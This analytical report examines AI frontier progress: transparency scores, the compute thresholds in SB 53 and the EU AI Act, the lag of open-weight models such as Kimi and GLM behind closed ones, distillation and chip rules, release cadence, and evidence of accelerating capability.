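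Developers of open models scored higher on average, mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Based on the published scores and group averages, the average is about 50 points for the five open developers and about 35 for the eight closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models forecasters care about most, average 30, which is below the closed group.

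Publishing weights reveals a model's size and architecture but leaves many other transparency indicators unmet. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

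OpenAI's result shows a limit of scoring companies by their flagship models. The index counts OpenAI as a closed developer and gives it no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. OpenAI had published that information for gpt-oss a few months earlier, so it is evidently choosing to withhold it for its strongest models.

Stanford's annual AI Index found that an API was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025 and that few developers shared their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

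### What the law requires at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on its intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a general safety framework. The law has no exemption for open-weight models, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose a model's size, data or training compute.

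The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. They must also prepare technical documentation, including the model's size and training compute, but they don't have to make it public. Regulators can request it, and companies building on the model receive part of it.

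The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Open models with a free licence are exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but they still need a training summary and a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. gpt-oss-120b probably qualifies, with its Apache 2.0 licence and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B would be too large to qualify. The Commission's guidelines also exclude licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users, so models under Meta's Llama licence don't qualify, whatever their size.

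The table applies both thresholds to models from earlier sections, regardless of when the laws took effect. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | ECI | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | No | No |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 127.4 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | Yes | No |
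| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 147 | Yes | Yes |

Neither threshold sorts these models by capability. Llama 3.1-405B is above the EU's threshold while the stronger Maverick is below it, and the same is true of GPT-4.5 and the stronger GPT-5 under California's. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that this mismatch will continue. A company that has trained one model above California's threshold still needs a safety framework, but the law requires a release report only for the models above it. The law would not necessarily have required a report for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card.

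An advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it, while capability becomes clear only afterwards. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would bring in GPT-5 but still leave out gpt-oss-120b. It would also bring in Llama 3.1-405B, which is now far behind the frontier, so covering efficient new models would mean more paperwork for weaker ones.

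The public often can't tell which side of a threshold a closed model is on. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and if the true value is just over 1.5 times as high, GPT-5 is above California's threshold too. OpenAI knows whether it is, but neither law requires the company to tell the public.

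## DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM: how far open-weight releases trail

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), three points below OpenAI's o1, which was then five weeks old. By these scores, no leading open-weight model since has come as close to the closed frontier. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about three months to more than seven, partly because they use different measures.

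### Which releases came with weights

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. Alibaba took the open-weight lead in July with a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released eleven days later, scores four points lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took the lead in November, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. The leaders in 2026 were Kimi K2.5 in January, Kimi K2.6 in April and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), in June. Epoch AI lists the weights of all three as open.

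Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba sells its strongest Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, only through an API. Qwen3.7-Max came out in May 2026 and scores 153.6, above every open-weight model of the time. Mistaking it for an open-weight model would date the first downloadable model at the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) ten weeks too early. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised in July to publish the weights of its next model, Qwen3.8. Even an immediate release would not have changed the open-weight record, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher.

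The weights can also come out later than the model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot released them that day. Epoch AI dates the model to 16 July, which is right for charting capability but eleven days too early for tracking when outsiders could download it.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation, according to TechNode (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cybersecurity. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's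 Daily Online, 2026) calls it the world's largest open model by parameter count.

### Epoch's day-by-day method

Epoch calculates a lag for every day in a period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was no better than that one. The lag is the number of days between the two dates.

Write $O(t)$ for the best open-weight score on day $t$ and $F(s)$ for the record score on an earlier day $s$. The simplest version of the lag is:

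$$L(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : F(s) \le O(t) \,\}$$

In practice, this counts from the day a closed model first passed the open model's score.

Epoch's main estimate uses a looser comparison because the scores are uncertain. Epoch refits the index many times to resampled results, and treats the open model as having plausibly caught up if it outscores the other model in at least 5% of the refits.

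With this rule, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Requiring the open model's central score to be strictly higher raises the average to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

The six-month figure fits the score gap better. At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. The looser rule also makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier. An open model with few benchmark results has a wide interval, so it beats better models in more of the refits. Four months is therefore best read as the shortest lag reasonably consistent with the data.

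Epoch's earlier study, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and about 7 points. The rise from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the earlier average covers January 2023 to October 2025 and the later one covers five months. The point gaps are even harder to compare. In October 2025, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are 2.9 points apart in the September 2026 scores.

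Applying the strict rule to the September 2026 scores throughout avoids that problem. The average lag is then about five months for 2025 and seven for the first five months of 2026, so it probably did grow.

### Two examples, and why the lag is a sawtooth

DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 and came out 34 days after the frontier passed that level. The record had been o1-mini's 136.6 until 17 December 2024, when o1 arrived with 142.7.

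GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on 16 June 2026, beating the 150.3 of GPT-5 Pro, which held the record until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November 2025. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, the lag was 210 days, or seven months. Epoch's looser rule could shorten this a lot, since the intervals of GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily. If GLM-5.2 counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag runs from the next record, set by GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and falls to 187 days. If it also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag falls to 131 days.

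The lag grows by one day every day between open releases because the best open model stays the same. A new open model shortens the lag only if it passes another record set by a closed model. The table shows the lag on the day each model's weights came out, without and then with the new model, using central scores.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | ECI | First record above it | Lag without it, days | Lag with it, days |
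|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 130 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 update | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 162 | 162 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 220 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 286 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 256 | 153 |
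| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 251 | 144 |

(The table leaves out GLM-5.1, because Epoch gives no access type for it. If its weights were public on its release date, 7 April 2026, the lag fell 13 days before Kimi K2.6 arrived.)

Four of the nine models set an open-weight record without shortening the lag, though some came close. The R1 update scored 0.7 points below o1, a gap well within the uncertainty, and one more point would have cut the lag from 162 days to 58. This is a good reason for Epoch to allow for noise, even if its rule allows a little too much.

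The sawtooth makes the average depend on release cadence as well as on quality. Suppose a new open model arrives every $T$ months and always matches the frontier of $L_0$ months earlier. The lag then rises from $L_0$ to $L_0 + T$ before each release, and its average is:

$$\bar{L} = L_0 + \frac{T}{2}$$

If $L_0$ is four months, the average lag is six months when open models come out every four months and five months when they come out every two. The average falls even though each new model is as far behind at release as before. A forecaster who sees the average lag fall should check whether new models are closer to the frontier at release.

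The gap in points, by contrast, jumps when a closed developer sets a record and is flat otherwise. Kimi K2.6 was 7.5 points behind on its release day and almost 11 points behind three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi K3 cut the gap to about five points.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they define it differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) matches each open model with the closed model that performs most like it and counts from the closed model's release. Epoch counts from the day a better model replaced that closed model, which gives a shorter lag for the same results. Epoch puts DeepSeek-R1 five weeks behind, but the lag is more than four months if counted from the release of o1-mini, the record holder R1 beat.

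The gap also depends on which skill is tested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

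AISI concludes that open models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network attack weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

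Epoch's cybersecurity index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag in general capability at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models, which tend to do worse on private tests, according to Epoch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example in GLM-5.2. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.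 Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI's scores also show how much the size of this effect depends on the comparison:

| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Percentage scores near the top of a test understate differences between models, so odds are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's odds of passing are five times GLM-5.2's on the private test but only 1.4 times on the public one, a pattern that training towards public tests would produce. But Claude Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at PortBench. The private gap is real, but two tests are not enough to tell how much of it comes from training towards benchmarks.

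The lag does not show up on saturated tests. GLM-5.2 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's three mathematics tests, where every model in the comparison scored at least 95%.

Badly configured hosting can cause the opposite error. Testers often run open models through outside companies, whose set-ups may make the models perform worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

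Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier vary widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. GPT-5.5 was three months old when Moonshot published K3's weights, which implies a lag of about three months. On the ECI, K3's lag is nearly five months. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was far behind the frontier in cybersecurity and mathematics.

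All these figures compare public releases, but closed developers hold back some of their strongest models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model and that Z.ai probably takes days. If a closed developer waits three months and Z.ai a week, a public lag of six months means the laboratories are almost nine months apart. Restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview add to the gap, since Epoch can include only models with enough public benchmark results.

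### How much of the catching up is distillation

A developer can train its model on answers collected from a competitor's API. OpenAI and Anthropic warned US policymakers in July 2026 that Chinese companies may be doing this on a large scale to build cheaper models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, but unlike outsiders, they can see how customers use their APIs.

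The low training compute of open models is poor evidence of copying, because better methods can also reduce compute on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 9% of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores less than two points lower. Similarly, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute and scored 12 points higher.

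The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This makes some sense, at least for cybersecurity, because closed developers block many hacking requests and a company copying their models would collect few useful examples. But a company that focused on popular benchmarks would get a similarly uneven model without copying anyone.

Lambert gives distillation less weight than Z.ai's skill, its narrower focus on text and coding, and its quick releases. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the gains to more post-training, with more compute and a larger, more varied set of tasks. This kind of reinforcement learning needs practice environments and the systems to run them, which a developer can't get by collecting a competitor's answers. Lambert also reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese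 laboratories, which may be buying many of the same training environments as their US competitors.

This argument is convincing, but it shows only that distillation isn't enough by itself. Copied answers could still give a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, and Lambert mentions a recent paper on simple ways to extract closed models' reasoning. No outsider has measured what share of the gains comes from copying.

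Copying requires access, so if open developers depend on it heavily, forecasters should expect them to take longer to match abilities that closed laboratories restrict. The lag should also grow as those laboratories get better at blocking the collection of their models' outputs. Cybersecurity offers an early test. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict how quickly open models will repeat them. Epoch's October result puts GLM-5.3 no later than the frontier of mid-April, so open models had not clearly caught up with those jumps after six months. That lag is normal, so it is not yet evidence either way about how heavily open developers depend on copying.

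US companies disagree about policy on open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and institutions, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against restricting them prematurely. OpenAI, which had warned about distillation, signed within days. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never called for a ban on open weights, but he supported action against industrial-scale distillation, limits on chip sales to China and safety tests for all powerful models.

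### Chips and the pace of Chinese releases

Chinese laboratories have been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which lets them train on hardware they can't import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

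The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart, which is consistent with that estimate. The estimate is a worst case because the rule requires licences, and the US government may grant some.

If every open developer released a model every twelve months instead of every six, the formula above implies that the average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. New models would probably be further behind, since a developer with less compute can run fewer experiments. If only Moonshot slowed down, the effect would be much smaller. Different companies set the open-weight records of July 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, so a competitor could fill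 many of the gaps.

Developers can offset some of the loss with better methods. Moonshot says K3's design gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute. Xinhua reports this as an increase of 250 percent, which would be 3.5 times. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year, and at that rate a 2.5-fold gain takes about six months, so Moonshot's claim is plausible but not unusual. GLM-5.3 also shows that a company can make large gains without pre-training a new model, though reinforcement learning needs many chips too.

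A company needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware, and several American hosts offered it almost immediately. Chip restrictions can therefore delay the next open model, but they do little to limit the use of models already released.

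Both governments are also considering controls on the models themselves. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to require government approval before companies share frontier AI models internationally. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, so the immediate effect would be small, but China would have a legal framework it could tighten later. In the United States, a Department of Homeland Security order restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

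### When a capability becomes downloadable

Forecasters usually want to know how long it will take before anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed one. The table shows how long after each closed-model record an open-weight model with at least the same central score became available. The average lag doesn't measure this directly, because it is counted back from the best open model.

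| Closed record | Released | ECI | First open-weight match | Wait, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 |
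| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 |

The median wait for an open model to match a record is just over seven months, and the range is from four to nine and a half. The ten cases are less informative than they look, because only five open releases account for all of them. The median is also slightly too low, since it leaves out records that no open model had matched. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro's record was still unmatched six months after the model's release.

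A reasonable starting estimate is therefore six to nine months for an open-weight model to match a new public record on general benchmarks. Matching performance on private tests or in real work probably takes longer. Forecasters worried about a laboratory's unreleased capability should count from the date the laboratory first had it, if they can find that date. The November chip rule is a reason to give more weight to the upper end of the range in 2027, but there is no data yet on how strictly the US government will apply it.

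The size of the lag matters less for a specific danger than whether an open model is already capable enough to cause it. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. At the time, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

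## GPT-4's year in the lead and the shorter leads that followed

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top spot then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was o1's, at 98 days.

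GPT-4's lead was seven times as long as the median lead since, but progress on the ECI has only sped up from about 6 points a year to about 14. Leads also became shorter for reasons that have little to do with progress.

Epoch AI counts any rise in the central score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but GPT-4's confidence interval is more than nine points wide. If a model had to beat the previous leader by at least two points to take the lead, the top spot in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 would change nine times after GPT-4 instead of 17. The median lead would rise from 48 days to about 100, and GPT-4's lead would grow to 426 days.

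The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become fiercer since. Rivals caught up during GPT-4's year. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, almost seven points behind GPT-4, and its successor drew level. But rivals account for only about half of the later changes in the lead. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 later leaders in the September data, and eight of them replaced another OpenAI model.

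OpenAI has held the top spot for much longer than any one of its recent models has. It led for all but 39 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Google took the lead twice, for 16 and 23 days. The short leads are therefore mostly a result of OpenAI replacing its own models rather than rivals taking turns at the top, though competition may still have pushed OpenAI to release each improvement sooner.

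### How often companies release models

Published counts all show that companies release models more often than in 2023, but the rates vary widely. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which its software compiled automatically from public trackers, lists 21 models from ten developers in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Another 55 came out in the first seven months of 2026. That pace would bring the year's total to about 94, so growth has slowed a lot.

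In *Still So Early*, Berjikly counts major releases from three leading developers and finds that the average gap between releases fell from 51 days in 2023 to 15 in 2026. The essay also mentions more than 250 new models in a single quarter, or nearly three a day. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a rate of two every three days.

The definition matters even for a single company. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts flagships and major versions. Mark Sullivan's 2026 article for Fast Company, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, counts flagships. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) counts major closed models of all sizes, and LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts every variant. The table shows the results for OpenAI, with Epoch's ECI records for comparison.

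| Source | What it counts | Period | OpenAI releases | Average gap, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major versions | July 2025 to June 2026 | 5 | 73 |
| Epoch AI | ECI records | July 2025 to June 2026 | 6 | 61 |
| Sullivan | Flagships | First half of 2026 | About 4 | 46 |
| Amar Ujala | Major closed models | 1 January to 18 November 2026 | 14 | 23 |
| LM Market Cap | Every variant | 180 days in 2026 | 32 | 6 |

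The periods differ, but most of the twelvefold range comes from the definitions, which are also hard to apply consistently. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, yet it counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also counts no Meta releases in the year to June 2026, although Muse Spark came out that April. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight closed models in ten days, but two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

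Releases have increased faster than records. Keenable's count of releases rose by 53% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of ECI records rose from six to seven. Epoch's data list 20 releases between 10 June and 13 August 2026, about one every three days, and none set a record. They came from ten companies, which each averaged about one release a month.

Models below the top still improved in those two months. Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Claude Fable 5's record, and Kimi K3 raised the open-weight record by five points. The lowest-scoring of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models equalled GPT-5.3 Codex, which had held the overall record in February. Buyers had more models to choose from at that level by August, but a chart of record scores doesn't show this because the overall record did not change.

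The trend depends on the choice of index too. Keenable also tracks the leaders on a different benchmark index and averages the last five gaps between them. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation on the ECI gives 58, 48 and 41 days, a much smaller decline with no rebound.

### Larger steps and shorter gaps

The frontier's growth rate is the size of the average step divided by the time between steps:

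$$\text{growth} = \frac{\text{points gained per record}}{\text{time between records}}$$

Epoch's September data have separate series of records for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The table uses the first and last record of each series, except that the middle row starts the non-reasoning series one model later.

| Series | Average gap, days | Average gain, points | Growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
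| Non-reasoning, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 80 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Non-reasoning, Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 46 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Reasoning, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 2.2 | 14.9 |

Epoch fits a line through all the records in each series, which gives about 6 and 14 points a year.

The first and last rows show that reasoning records came a third sooner and added about 70% more points each. The larger steps alone would have raised growth to 9.9 points a year and the shorter gaps alone to 8.8, so the larger steps explain somewhat more of the faster growth.

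Shorter gaps between records help explain reasoning models' faster growth only if GPT-4's year in the lead is included. That year accounts for almost half of the time covered by the non-reasoning series but only 0.3 points of its 11.4-point gain. After Claude 3 Opus, non-reasoning records came slightly more often than reasoning records did later, so reasoning models' larger steps explain all of the remaining difference in growth. Starting with Claude 3 Opus makes non-reasoning growth look faster, because it leaves out the long wait but includes the rapid gains that followed. Still, forecasters shouldn't put much weight on a change in how often records are set when it comes from one interval.

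The two series also overlap, so they don't cleanly separate the periods before and after o1-mini. Five of the ten non-reasoning records came out after o1-mini, and all but GPT-4.5 scored below it. Across both series, the record rose 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Then o1-mini added 6.6 points in one step, which neither series counts as growth. Later reasoning models added another 25.8 points over 21 months.

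Releasing models more often has little effect on scores by itself. Suppose the best models that developers have built improve steadily by 14 points a year, and that a new one comes out every $T$ days. The best public model is up to date on its release day and falls steadily behind until the next release, so its average shortfall is $14T/(2 \times 365)$ points. Moving from 80-day to 53-day releases reduces the shortfall by:

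$$\frac{14 \times (80 - 53)}{2 \times 365} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The half-point gain happens once, when the time between releases changes, whereas a rise from 6 to 14 points a year adds eight extra points every year. A trend line fitted through the release dates wouldn't show the half point, because every model in this example lies on the same line whatever the gap between releases.

Frequent releases can also raise the record score by luck. The interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a typical error of about two points. If several equally good models had independent errors of that size, the highest of three scores would be 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest of ten would be 3.1 points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors. It is still a reason to distrust a speed-up of only a point or two that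 coincides with a burst of releases.

### Testing for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

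A flexible curve can fit past data very well and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured how well the curve predicted later scores, mainly those in the next six months. Then it added one more observation to the early part and repeated the test, continuing until the end of the series.

On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well. The test is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but it can't establish the exact growth rate or whether the pace is still increasing.

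More frequent releases don't explain the result. Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of the data, and the broad conclusions held in all of them. One version joins successive records with straight lines and takes a value for every day, so a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress. Another uses only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All three measures with positive results rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so the results are not independent. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work like this. But the WeirdML series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

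An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to data up to December 2025. Growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the latest date in the interval, 19 August, also comes before them.

The method probably explains the early date, which otherwise seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. Connected lines can't represent a sudden jump like o1-mini's, so the closest fit starts rising more steeply a few months earlier. Epoch's April 2026 test allowed a jump, so it is the better guide to what happened in 2024.

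### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that even limited self-improvement by AI should speed up product releases at the companies that have it. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Engineers at both companies use their own models to write software, including the systems that train and test the next model, so each model could help them release the next one sooner.

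SwiftAlerts tested the claim by plotting major releases since 2023. By June 2026, Anthropic had roughly tripled its rate to six releases a year, and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate to five. DeepSeek's pace was steady, and Google's was nearly flat through 2025 before a burst of releases in spring 2026. SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern Mollick described exists, but that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could also produce it.

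The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. A threefold rise to six releases a year means that Anthropic started from about two. If eight releases fell at random across two years, at least six would land in the second year about one time in seven. Companies probably space their releases more evenly than that, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, but still a possible one.

The pattern also became less clear within months. According to Sullivan, the average gap between Anthropic's flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half up to September, while OpenAI's rose from 46 days to 51. Amar Ujala reports that Google released four models between 7 October and 18 November, more than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta did. Either Google had suddenly begun to benefit from self-improvement too, or release frequency is a poor test of it.

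Sullivan found that the time between entirely new flagships changed little at Anthropic or OpenAI during 2026. Much of the increase in releases came from cheaper or more specialised versions of existing models. These cost far less to produce than a new flagship, especially when a company distils a larger model or repeats only the post-training.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release models more often. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC told Sullivan he attributed the more frequent releases to a better understanding of what customers want and to pressure from open-weight developers. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, said laboratories time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

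Segreto points out in *The Release Clock* that some of the drop in time between releases can happen only once. Developers used to save their improvements for an annual flagship and now release them in smaller instalments. Once a company has made this switch, it needs faster training or faster research to shorten the gaps much further.

Capability scores are better evidence of faster progress than release dates. In One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, Mollick argues that capability gains are accelerating as well as releases. He cites METR's time horizon, similar estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, and GDPval, a test that compares AI with human experts in many occupations. These measures support his view that progress has sped up, but they don't show that AI caused the speedup.

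Anthropic examined both questions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using its own version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to its earlier record models and another to its later ones. The second slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the first, depending on which earlier model marked the break.

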